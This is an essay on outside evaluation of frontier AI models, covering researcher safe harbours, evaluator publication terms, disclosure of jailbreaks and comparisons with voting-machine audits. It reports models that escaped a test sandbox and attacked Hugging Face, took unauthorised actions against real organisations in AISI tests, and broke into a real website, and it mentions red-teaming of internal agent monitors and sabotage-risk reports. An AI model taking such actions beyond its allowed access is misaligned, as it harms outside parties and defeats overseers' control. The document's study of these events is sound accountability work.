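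OpenAI and Anthropic still kept fairly tight control over outside research in January 2026, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. OpenAI chose members of its testing network from applicants and commissioned their work, which for some took only five to ten hours a year. It ran a separate application scheme for research on safety and misuse.

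Anthropic's disclosure policy covered people who tested its systems "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability and did no more than they needed to prove it existed. That suits someone looking for a security flaw in a login page. It isn't clear that such a policy would protect a researcher measuring how often a model flatters its users, since she needs thousands of conversations and may end up with a statistic instead of a vulnerability.

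### The Justice Department's policy and its limits

The Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers made a criminal referral like Voatz's less threatening. Under the policy, a researcher acts in good faith if she accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, works in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and uses what she learns primarily to promote security or safety.

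AI researchers have trouble with the first part, because a model that gives racist answers or helps a user plan self-harm may have no security flaw in the usual sense. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department to explain how the policy applied to AI, then wrote its own framework without waiting for an answer. The policy also instructs only federal prosecutors, and states have their own computer-crime laws.

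### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

HackerOne launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January 2026. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant researchers "limited exemptions" from its terms of service, and support them if a third party brings a claim (HackerOne, 2026). The promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls, so it may not protect someone who tests a shop's chatbot if another company supplies the underlying model.

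Researchers must test in good faith, stay within the systems the company has listed and responsibly disclose what they find. Under HackerOne's guidance, they should ask first if they are unsure whether something is allowed.

Two of the framework's rules deal with problems in older policies. The company may not decide by itself whether research was in good faith, and if it disagrees with the researcher, HackerOne says both should look to established best practice. The company also can't withdraw protection from research that already qualified.

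It is hard to say how many companies have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbour. The launch announcement named Anthropic as a HackerOne customer but listed no adopters. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for security research by default, but customers must opt in to the AI version. Adopters display a badge, so researchers can check a particular company before starting.

The published list of promises does not include keeping a researcher's account open. Waiving some terms of service might have that effect, but the phrase "limited exemptions" is vague enough to be disputed.

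### A promise, a contract or a law?

A company can publish a safe harbour promise quickly and can usually change it just as quickly. HackerOne's rules keep past research protected, but if a company leaves the scheme halfway through a long study, the researcher's later tests might have no protection.

A contract is harder to change because both sides have to agree. It can also be much more specific. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, for example, specifies how to appeal when OpenAI refuses a request. But a contract protects only the people who have signed it, and the developer chooses whom to sign with.

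Only a law can protect people whom the company doesn't know or would rather keep out. Switzerland's 2022 ordinance on internet voting protects researchers by barring the owner of the code from suing them just for publishing early. But laws are slow and often address older problems. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a proposed US law, included a safe harbour for research on social media. In 2024, Klyman and colleagues concluded that the bill probably left out the main AI platforms and asked Congress to add them.

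The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires some protection for independent research on social media platforms. Klyman and colleagues cited it as a precedent and argued that governments should impose safe harbours on AI companies that would not adopt them voluntarily. That seems right for uninvited researchers, since companies have the least reason to make promises to the researchers they find most troublesome.

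### The three dismissals at OpenAI

The dismissals became public on 1 October 2026. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who was METR's technical contact, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes a 9 October statement in which OpenAI said that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies" on handling sensitive information. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), OpenAI also said that the investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the three researchers had disclosed, and that it did not dismiss people for raising concerns. The company praised the researchers' work and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

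OpenAI had some reason to worry about leaks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected the three researchers of passing model designs to an outside expert. The article also reported that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met.

The researchers gave their side in a four-page letter on 8 October and in separate posts, which Forlini (2026) summarised in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that when she no longer needed it she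 asked the IT department to remove it, but nobody did.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. All three denied leaking concerns about the Astra model to the technology news site The Information. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

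At the end of the month, twenty House Democrats gave more details in a letter to Sam Altman. The letter said OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research. The researchers maintained that they had never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that the Democrats wanted to know what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal.

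Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still reveal too much, and a company can enforce a real secrecy rule more strictly against people it finds difficult. The disappearing messages would hide a leak, but people who worry about security also commonly use them as a precaution, so outsiders would need to see OpenAI's evidence to judge the two accounts.

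Whistleblower law may not help the researchers, even if they are right on every point. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) quoted Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI. Bullock said that California protects employees who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who go to private organisations or the press. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside AI safety groups, and he thought there probably shouldn't be one. Nolan also noted that companies were inviting some of these same groups in.

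A bill in Congress would leave much the same gap. Senators from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May of that year. It would protect workers who take a warning about AI to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. A worker whose employer retaliated could get the job back and double the lost pay. The bill had not left committee by June 2026 and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

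Written permission would probably have helped Korbak more than either law. When a company brings in an evaluator, the agreement could state what the contact person may share and who decides in doubtful cases. OpenAI's list of employees whom Apollo Research may talk to gives those employees some protection, but it may make other employees warier of answering questions.

### Is a promise not to sue worth much if the company can close the account?

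A researcher who bought a voting machine on eBay could keep it even if the vendor objected. Researchers at the 2023 election security forum had a safe harbour but still had to return the machines. Frontier models on their developers' servers are more like the forum machines.

The risk of suspension seems to affect what researchers test. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues observed that a large share of independent testing involved Meta's Llama models, which anyone could download and run without an account that Meta could close. But researchers also studied OpenAI's models heavily, because they were powerful and widely used and OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. So the risk doesn't stop everyone, though it may push people towards safer questions. Some researchers chose to test milder attacks because they were unsure how the companies would react.

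Invited evaluators can run into the same problem. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research information for an independent audit. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and limited the auditors to data from a single week of the operation. A safe harbour that only protected METR from lawsuits would not have given it access to more data.

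Legal protection is still worth having. Some universities and research groups have lawyers review projects before they start, and the lawyers may reject work that the terms of service forbid. A waiver removes that obstacle, even for a researcher willing to risk losing an account. The legal threat is also real. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to collect its evidence, although that was a dispute between two companies, not a case against an independent researcher.

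The lesson from voting mostly holds for models that run on a developer's servers. Researchers who study those models need protection from losing their accounts at least as much as from legal action. Those who study downloadable models mainly need the legal protection.

Neither half of the safe harbour can do much about favouritism. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped them get into its access programmes. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre also described a worry that upsetting a company could keep a researcher from getting a job there later. Independent review of applications would help with the first problem, but it's hard to think of a rule that would fix the second.

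### Would a safe harbour shelter abusers?

Someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack could claim to be a safety researcher, and a company might reasonably fear that a safe harbour would prevent it from acting against that person. That depends on how the safe harbour defines good faith and who checks that a researcher meets the definition.

Most definitions follow the Justice Department's, but small changes can matter. IBM (2025) requires researchers to avoid harm to individuals, the public "and IBM". A company could try to treat bad publicity as harm to itself, much as Swiss Post's 2019 agreement banned actions intended to damage its reputation. Longpre and colleagues instead broadened the definition from security flaws to any unwanted behaviour that a company's rules normally forbid. This covers the research people want to do, but also requests that look exactly like misuse.

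A court or an arbitrator can usually tell good-faith researchers from abusers afterwards by looking at what they did. A researcher who reported the flaw, deleted other people's data and kept the dangerous details private can prove good faith, but a criminal who used the flaw to steal something cannot. Demanding money for keeping quiet is not good faith under any of these definitions. Because lawsuits come after the event, when this conduct can be examined, the legal safe harbour gives abusers very little.

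Protecting researchers' accounts is harder, because the company has to decide while the requests are still coming in. If someone asks a model fifty times how to make a pathogen more infectious, the company can't wait for a court to work out why. Safety testing can also add risk, because a researcher's working jailbreak can leak, and some of the people who get it may not have been able to find one themselves. Klyman and colleagues therefore went too far when they wrote that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks", arguing that foreign adversaries would find the same flaws anyway.

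Vetting researchers in advance would deal with much of this. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let universities and nonprofits approve researchers and give them traceable access. Each institution would be responsible for any misuse by the people it approved. The University of Michigan already played a similar role in giving researchers access to Meta's social media data. A company could then leave approved accounts open during risky tests and still shut down an unapproved account that sent the same prompts.

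The weakness is that a company could approve only a few friendly institutions, and people without an institution would be left out. Longpre and colleagues also suggest an open appeals process with independent reviewers, which would be slower but available to anyone. Southen, an artist who found a flaw that a company didn't want to hear about, would probably have needed that process.

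## Who should decide what evaluators publish, and when?

Uninvited researchers can lose their accounts, but no company edits what they write. Evaluators who work inside a company see much more, and in return they accept limits on what they can tell the public. Under the agreements OpenAI announced in November 2026, Apollo Research and Transluce write their own conclusions, but OpenAI can ask them to remove some of the evidence.

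### Four powers over a report

A publication clause can let a company read a report early, delay it, redact it or forbid it. Each of these powers has a good use but has also caused trouble in a dispute over voting technology.

| Power | Good use | Trouble in a voting dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Read it early | Correct errors and start repairs | Sequoia's lawyer complained about the New Jersey report, and the judge suspended its release |
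| Delay it | Let users install a fix before attackers learn of the flaw | Swiss Post could restart its 45-day wait in 2019 by sending another email |
| Redact it | Keep trade secrets and working attacks private | Parts of the New Jersey report stayed secret for two years and turned out not to need protection |
| Forbid it | Protect people from an attack that nobody can yet stop | The sealed Georgia report took months to reach the federal cybersecurity agency |

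Agreements often combine these powers. If an evaluator needs the company's approval to publish, the company has all four. In 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that pre-release results from outside testers were subject to an NDA or OpenAI's prior approval. It also had the final say over its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. A company can reasonably decide what goes into its own document, as long as the evaluator can publish a separate one.

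The power to delay publication can also become the power to block it, even if nobody decides to block it. Under the 2024 rules of OpenAI's programme for reporting security flaws, researchers had to keep the details confidential until the company authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. But a researcher who had heard nothing after 90 days still needed permission to publish.

### What the evaluators inside OpenAI can publish

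OpenAI's September 2026 principles for outside assessments would give companies time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions, Constantin reported. The protocols OpenAI announced for its November pilots also provide for "responsible disclosure periods". Such a period is a real deadline only if the agreement fixes its length and prevents the company from extending it on its own.

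Transluce has editorial control over its report, except that OpenAI gets the report in advance and can request redactions of "intellectual property and other non-public information". Transluce can appeal to the board's Safety and Security Committee over both redactions and access, and the committee gets the unredacted findings.

Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will examine at least one. OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep unreleased models secret. But if Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving OpenAI's own staff, the committee would learn about it but the public would not. Outsiders have no other way to examine such a model, so this restriction will probably harm the public more than the redactions.

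Apollo will publish two reports, one on what OpenAI's training encourages and another on OpenAI's tests, its internal use of models and whether anyone could detect misbehaviour. Apollo's terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". This rule is useful but hard to enforce, because a company would rarely give embarrassment as its reason, and an embarrassing passage about an internal system will usually contain something confidential too.

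Apollo also faces a restriction on publishing what OpenAI employees tell it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a safety monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this if it can establish it independently, perhaps from the monitoring records. Otherwise it needs OpenAI to confirm the fact in an official statement, called a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. NPR reported that OpenAI has a process for giving evaluators such statements about things they learn informally.

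This rule is reasonable in some ways, because employees misremember things and talk about projects they only half know, and an official statement gives the public something to hold the company to. But the rule leaves OpenAI to decide whether to confirm damaging claims about itself. A request for an attestation could also reveal which employee talked, since Apollo can speak freely only with employees on an approved list.

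### What can an evaluator say about its restrictions?

Apollo Research and Transluce can both tell the public how the restrictions affected their work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of its pilot.

METR (2025) reviewed the methods OpenAI had used to assess the risks of gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download. METR had recommended that OpenAI give clearer criteria for its risk thresholds. In its post, METR mentioned differences between an early draft of an OpenAI paper and the published version to show how the company had followed up. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considers unpublished drafts confidential.

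At OpenAI's request, METR removed material that gave readers some evidence about whether OpenAI had acted on METR's advice. METR explained the change in a footnote and said that its conclusions were the same. Without the footnote, readers would have had no reason to suspect that OpenAI had asked for any change.

Apollo used its right to speak much earlier. EconoTimes reported that by 4 December, less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the pilot, Apollo was publicly complaining that OpenAI had narrowed it. Most of the four-month pilot remained, so OpenAI could still widen the access. If Apollo had been allowed to describe the problem only in its final report, the complaint would have come too late to change the pilot.

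But a description of what is missing can't replace the missing evidence. If Apollo reports that OpenAI removed the evidence for a finding, other researchers can't check Apollo's reasoning, and readers have to trust Apollo instead of OpenAI. Appel had the same problem in 2008, when he could tell New Jersey's voters that a judge had blocked his report but not what was wrong with their machines.

### How METR judged Anthropic's redactions

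Anthropic asked METR to judge its redactions in public, which goes further than allowing an evaluator to mention them. In 2025 the company wrote a report on sabotage risk, the risk that its models will take harmful actions of their own that contribute to a catastrophe. It gave METR both the full text and the version it planned to publish.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the redactions by four criteria:

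1. Scope: how much Anthropic removed, and what kind of material it was.
2. Justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly.
3. Balance: whether the redactions were a reasonable compromise between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
4. Materiality: whether anything Anthropic removed mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

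The redactions were fairly small. Anthropic withheld technical details about how it trains models and filters their training data, how its models differ between generations, and how far its internal research has progressed. It said publicly that some of these details could help people misuse the models and some were commercially sensitive, and METR agreed with both reasons. Anthropic also marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, so readers knew the rest of the text was complete.

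METR did ask for one improvement, a summary of information Anthropic had removed about how it ruled out dramatic differences in ability between certain models. METR's own conclusions depended partly on that information. Anthropic added the summary, and the public version now says that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Claude Opus 4, but it omits the figure. This is a good compromise because it tells readers what kind of evidence METR relied on.

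The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic made five redactions and explained each in a footnote, citing intellectual property for four and public safety for the fifth. METR noted that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. METR would also have added "operational security" to the public safety label. It thought that publishing any of the five passages in full would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, but that Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside.

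Readers of the two reviews can see where Anthropic removed text, why it did so, and whether METR, an outsider that read the missing text, found the reasons convincing. They can't see the text itself, so they can't tell whether METR was too generous. Anthropic decided what to remove, so when METR disagreed about part of a passage, it could say so but couldn't publish the information.

METR dropped or downgraded several of its objections to Anthropic's 2026 report after private correspondence with the company, based partly on evidence that was never in the report. In one case METR explained that Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for signs that they rewarded power-seeking, and had told METR that the scan failed on 4% of them but that people had checked those tasks by hand. In another case METR wrote only that Anthropic had shared some information about the cause of a change in the model's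 behaviour, and that this had resolved the issue.

METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have put each piece of this private information in its report. This is a large gap in an otherwise careful process. Readers can see a redaction and ask about it, but a company can avoid that by leaving awkward material out of the report in the first place. METR does at least tell readers when it relied on information they can't see.

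The 2025 review also shows the value of letting a company read criticism early, because Anthropic had a chance to correct real weaknesses before publication. An earlier version listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published one listed nine minor and three significant. Anthropic had addressed some of METR's points by then, although some issues on the final list were new. But readers see only the final list, so they can't check whether METR dropped its other objections for good reasons.

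METR also published the checklist of assumptions it had asked Anthropic to confirm, but it could not publish Anthropic's answers. The checklist is still useful to the public because other evaluators can ask other developers to confirm the same assumptions.

### AEF-1 and time limits on redaction

Anthropic and OpenAI each worked out their own terms with evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to start from a common minimum instead. Its AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations and requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find (requirement 5.4). The Forum lists METR's 2026 report on four developers' internal models as an early use of the standard, along with work by Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio. Transluce used the standard at OpenAI, which should make the conditions there easier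 to compare with other evaluators' terms.

The Forum's open letter of September 2026 asked companies to limit their NDAs and let evaluators publish both findings and evidence. The only exception would be "a time-limited redaction process" to protect critical interests in:

- intellectual property
- customers' sensitive information
- individual privacy
- security
- public safety

OpenAI's terms with Transluce are much broader. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public, so a right to request redactions of "other non-public information" could cover almost any evidence. Under the Forum's list, OpenAI would have to say which interest a passage threatened. The passage in the Opus 4.6 report that was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property might not have qualified for redaction. Companies would probably object to losing that protection, but they could argue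 for adding another specific ground to the list.

"Time-limited" could mean that the company has a fixed number of days to propose redactions, or that the redactions themselves expire. Evaluators need a deadline for proposals so that a company can't delay a report by reviewing it slowly. Expiring redactions would help the public, because many secrets lose their value over time. Details of how a company trained a model may be worth a lot to competitors this year and very little in three years. A working method for making a pathogen more dangerous should stay secret much longer, so redactions should not all expire after the same period.

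### Who should hear about a flaw that several models share?

A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on other developers' models, but most publication clauses are written as if a flaw affects only one company. A researcher who reports such a prompt only to the company whose model she tested leaves the others exposed. If she publishes it once that company has fixed the flaw, she gives attackers a method that still works on other models.

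*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for handling such flaws. Researchers would follow agreed rules while testing and report each flaw on a standard form, so that the company could reproduce it and decide how urgent it was. Developers would run disclosure programmes covering a wide range of flaws and protect people who used the programmes from legal action. New shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect, including other developers and the companies that build products on their models.

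Software security already had much of this. The researchers who found Logjam waited for several browser makers at once, and agencies such as CISA can coordinate this kind of reporting. AI flaws are harder to fit into this system, partly because it isn't always clear what counts as a flaw or whether anyone can fix it.

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, deals with that problem by separating two kinds of flaw. One kind, security vulnerabilities, covers flaws that nearly everyone agrees are bad, that could soon help malicious people do harm, and that have a feasible fix. These include a few very serious weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to extend the deadline because the developer is making a real effort to fix the flaw. It may also warn other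 developers whose models could have the same weakness.

The other category, behavioural flaws, covers most of what Transluce studies, such as models that flatter or manipulate their users. Transluce decides case by case whether to give developers advance notice of these flaws. It asks whether the developer could fix the flaw in time and whether secrecy would make anyone safer. If a chatbot handles mental health crises badly and nobody knows how to fix it, staying silent for 60 days only keeps users from choosing a safer product. The distinction seems right, because attackers gain very little from learning that a model flatters people.

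Transluce can also withhold some of its attack prompts to test later whether the developer has fixed the general problem or just blocked the published examples. It may give no advance notice to companies that lack a reasonable safe harbour or have a pattern of retaliating against researchers, which gives developers a reason to adopt a safe harbour. But the policy has an exception for binding agreements, including NDAs, so the 60-day limit might not apply to a vulnerability that Transluce found while working inside a company.

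Developers still treat model behaviour separately from ordinary security. OpenAI's policy for assigning standard public ID numbers to security vulnerabilities excludes jailbreaks, false statements by models and ways around its content rules. OpenAI has other channels for reporting these, but the standard numbers let everyone who uses a piece of software see that they are discussing the same flaw. A common label is just as necessary for a jailbreak that works on five companies' models.

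In September 2026 OpenAI also began publishing reports about its own models' misbehaviour. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Other developers can use them to check their own models for the same problems. But the framework is voluntary and OpenAI is reporting on itself, so these reports are no substitute for publication by outsiders.

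### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

Evaluators who are free to decide what they publish and when can still achieve nothing if companies ignore their findings. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper and three co-authors, Belfer Center, November 2026) tried to measure how often companies respond. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and counted 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

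Most of these did not describe a danger, but the researchers classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might count as a safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks. Of those, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that explicitly credited the finding.

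Companies ignored at most 86% of the warnings, and probably fewer. The study would count a company as not having responded if it quietly fixed a flaw, or announced the fix without mentioning who had found it. Companies sometimes have good reasons to keep quiet about a safeguard, and evaluators may have told them about some flaws privately before publishing.

The result is still bad for the public, which can't tell whether a company fixed a problem quietly or didn't fix it. Some companies do explain what they did with outside advice. According to METR, OpenAI published a list of which recommendations it had applied for gpt-oss and why. If companies did this routinely, a later version of the Belfer study could measure their actual behaviour much better.

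The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. Publication alone did little in the voting disputes either. California's secretary of state acted within days because she had the power to withdraw approval, while New Jersey kept its machines after Appel's report was published.

### Deadlines, arbiters and confidential copies

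Fixed deadlines have a mixed record in voting. The 45-day limit for iVote's reviewers seems to have worked well, but New Jersey's judge suspended the date set in the court's own order. A deadline is useful only if the report comes out when time is up, even if the company is still unhappy with it.

AI agreements need separate deadlines for reviewing a report and for repairing a flaw. A company should be able to check a report for trade secrets in a few weeks. Repairs can take longer, especially if they require new training, but the whole report doesn't have to wait. An evaluator could publish its conclusions on time and withhold only the prompts an attacker could use, much as California's reviewers used a confidential annex.

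The best argument against a strict deadline is the Georgia case, where Dominion had no fix ready. An AI evaluator could face a worse problem if it found a way to get help with a biological weapon from a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies. In such cases the details should stay secret for as long as they are dangerous, but the public can still learn that the flaw exists.

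Somebody has to decide which details those are, and the company has a conflict of interest. The evaluator does too, to a lesser extent, because a dramatic report attracts attention. An independent arbiter could read the disputed passages and rule on each. New Jersey's judge did this fairly well for most of the report, but was very slow to rule on the last few passages. An arbiter for AI reports would also need a deadline, and enough technical knowledge to distinguish dangerous details from embarrassing ones.

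No one in the current AI agreements quite fills this role. METR has the technical knowledge, but it could only comment on Anthropic's decisions, and Anthropic had invited it. The Safety and Security Committee can hear Transluce's complaints about redactions, but it belongs to the board of the foundation behind OpenAI. The committee may well be fair, but readers would have more reason to trust a decision against publication if it came from outside the organisation.

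A confidential copy can also go to a body that can act before the public sees the report. In the Georgia case, CISA warned election officials a year before the public could read the report. Such a copy does a company very little harm, because a government agency or board committee can keep a trade secret.

The copy's usefulness depends on who gets it. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which is better than sending them only to the managers whose work Transluce is assessing. Managers have ignored private warnings before. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives about security months before the company's AI agents attacked other organisations. It reports that the executives ignored them and wanted the tests done as fast as possible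 so that the models would come out on time.

A regulator that could block a release would be a stronger recipient than a committee of the company's own foundation. It could also see results about internal models that the evaluator can't publish. But evaluators would still need to publish as well as report confidentially, because public bodies can have their own reasons to keep a problem quiet, as the states defending their voting machines in court did. An evaluator whose report will become public on a set date doesn't have to rely on the regulator's courage.

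## Which reasons for restricting access hold up, and where do AI models differ?

Companies have used secrecy to delay embarrassing reports, but some of their reasons for restricting access are good. People have illegally copied and shared voting software, and in 2026 attackers stole an access key from the evaluator METR. Elections can survive leaks of voting software if voters use paper ballots, because officials can then check a result without trusting the machine that counted the votes. AI does not yet have an equally good safeguard against the effects of a leak.

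### Trade secrets and staff time

A company can't take back secrets once it has shown them to an outsider. METR (2026) sorts the data it holds into four categories, and the most sensitive includes how developers design and train their models, when they plan to release them, and problems inside the company. A rival AI developer a few months behind could use a leaked training method almost immediately, whereas a voting vendor's competitor would probably gain much less from code written for another company's machines.

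That justifies controlling access but is a poor reason to refuse it. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. They suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict NDA. California's code reviewers worked under similar rules in 2007, and nothing suggests they leaked any of Sequoia's code.

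Reviews also take up staff time. The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating all of a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and that few people have both the testing skills and the specialist knowledge. But even small reviews can find a lot. METR's *Updates* (2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company and found several new vulnerabilities. In a similar exercise at OpenAI, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research also found new vulnerabilities in three weeks. The companies' own employees must have spent time helping, but the findings seem to have justified it.

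### How voting software got out in Georgia and Colorado

On 7 January 2021, the day after the riot at the US Capitol, a local Republican official and an Atlanta bail bondsman took a team from a data-forensics firm into the election office of Coffee County, Georgia, where two county election officials joined them. The team copied files from the election server, the voter check-in computers and the memory cards that store ballot data, according to documents Niesse reported in *Pro-Trump team copied Georgia election data, records show*. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that a nonprofit run by Sidney Powell, a lawyer allied with Donald Trump, paid $26,000 for the work.

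Outsiders got into the office at least three more times that month, and more than a dozen people in several states later opened the copies, according to the state investigation described in *What the GBI Missed in Coffee County* (Bower, 2023). An election-security group, not the state, revealed the breach in February 2022. The group was suing Georgia and played a recording of the bondsman boasting about the breach. That April a senior state election official still insisted, "It didn't happen." His office asked for a criminal investigation in August.

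Powell and the bondsman pleaded guilty to charges over the breach. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the rest of the case, including the charges against two local defendants who had pleaded not guilty. The prosecutor had argued that pursuing such minor figures was not in the state's interest, according to Georgia Recorder (2025).

In 2021, Tina Peters, the clerk in charge of elections in Mesa County, Colorado, sneaked in an outside computer expert, who copied the county's Dominion server while it was being updated. Images of the update, including passwords, then appeared online. A jury convicted her in 2024. Associated Press' *Colorado elections clerk Tina Peters released from prison after governor commutes sentence* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the conviction in April 2026 but ordered a new sentence, because the trial judge had wrongly punished her for what she said about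 election fraud. The governor shortened her nine-year sentence in May, after months of pressure from Trump, and she left prison on 1 June. Her parole terms don't stop her from working in elections again (Slevin, 2026, *Nothing in Tina Peters’ parole stops her from working in elections again*).

Neither breach involved researchers working under an access agreement. Officials with keys let people in without authority, and a vendor's contract can't stop an official who is willing to break the law. But the two cases do support one of the vendors' arguments. The people behind both breaches claimed to be investigating a rigged election, so it would be dangerous to let any official admit anyone who claims to be an investigator. Someone has to check who the examiners are and control what they take away.

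Dominion and Georgia's secretary of state said the copying of voting software in Coffee County posed no serious threat, and pointed to the trouble-free 2022 election, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Did Coffee County breach put future elections at risk?* If they were right, Georgia had less reason to worry about Halderman examining the same equipment under a court order. His report was more sensitive than a copy of the software because it explained how to carry out attacks. But the court withheld it even from CISA for months, while people with no right to the software could already search it for flaws.

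### What went wrong at the AI evaluators

In March 2026, attackers found a server that a METR researcher had accidentally left open to the internet, and stole a key for using AI models. Over three weeks they ran up usage worth about $600,000. METR took a long time to notice, partly because its tests normally involve heavy use and partly because the developer had given it free usage, so no bill arrived. The key worked only for models that the public could already use.

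In May, hackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff. Around the same time, METR had accidentally put some private model data in a database that outsiders could have reached through a bug. An independent security researcher reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. METR believes nobody took sensitive data in either incident.

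Evaluators can also lose control of the models they are testing. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well several models could break into simulated computer networks. It had switched off some of the developers' safeguards and allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of 122 runs, models took unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no evidence of real-world harm. It admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests live.

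Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers, accidentally connected models to the internet during tests that were meant to be offline. An OpenAI model then broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional target, according to OpenAI (2026). Models from Anthropic and Meta also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. A security expert quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) called keeping models offline a matter of "basic control measures".

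| Incident | What failed | Would a ban on outside examiners have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee and Mesa counties | Officials let people in without authority | No |
| METR's stolen key | A server was open to the internet | Perhaps, but any customer can lose a key like this one |
| METR's database | Private data was in the wrong place, behind a bug | Yes, because METR would have had no private data to lose |
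| AISI and Irregular | Models had internet access they didn't need or shouldn't have had | Yes, but a developer's own tests can fail in the same way |

The last problem affects developers too. Before OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face, they broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw, IT Brief New Zealand reported. OpenAI wrote that security needed to improve both where developers build models and where outside partners test them.

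Access creates some risk even when everyone is careful. Each evaluator that holds private data is another target for thieves, and each laboratory that runs a model without its usual safeguards is another place where the model can get out of control. But ordinary mistakes caused most of the trouble in 2026, and better access terms could prevent many of them. Evaluators who work on a developer's computers have less data to lose. Tests can run offline unless someone justifies internet access, as AISI now requires. Developers should have to follow the same rules when they run the tests themselves.

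### Can findings help attackers or cause false alarms?

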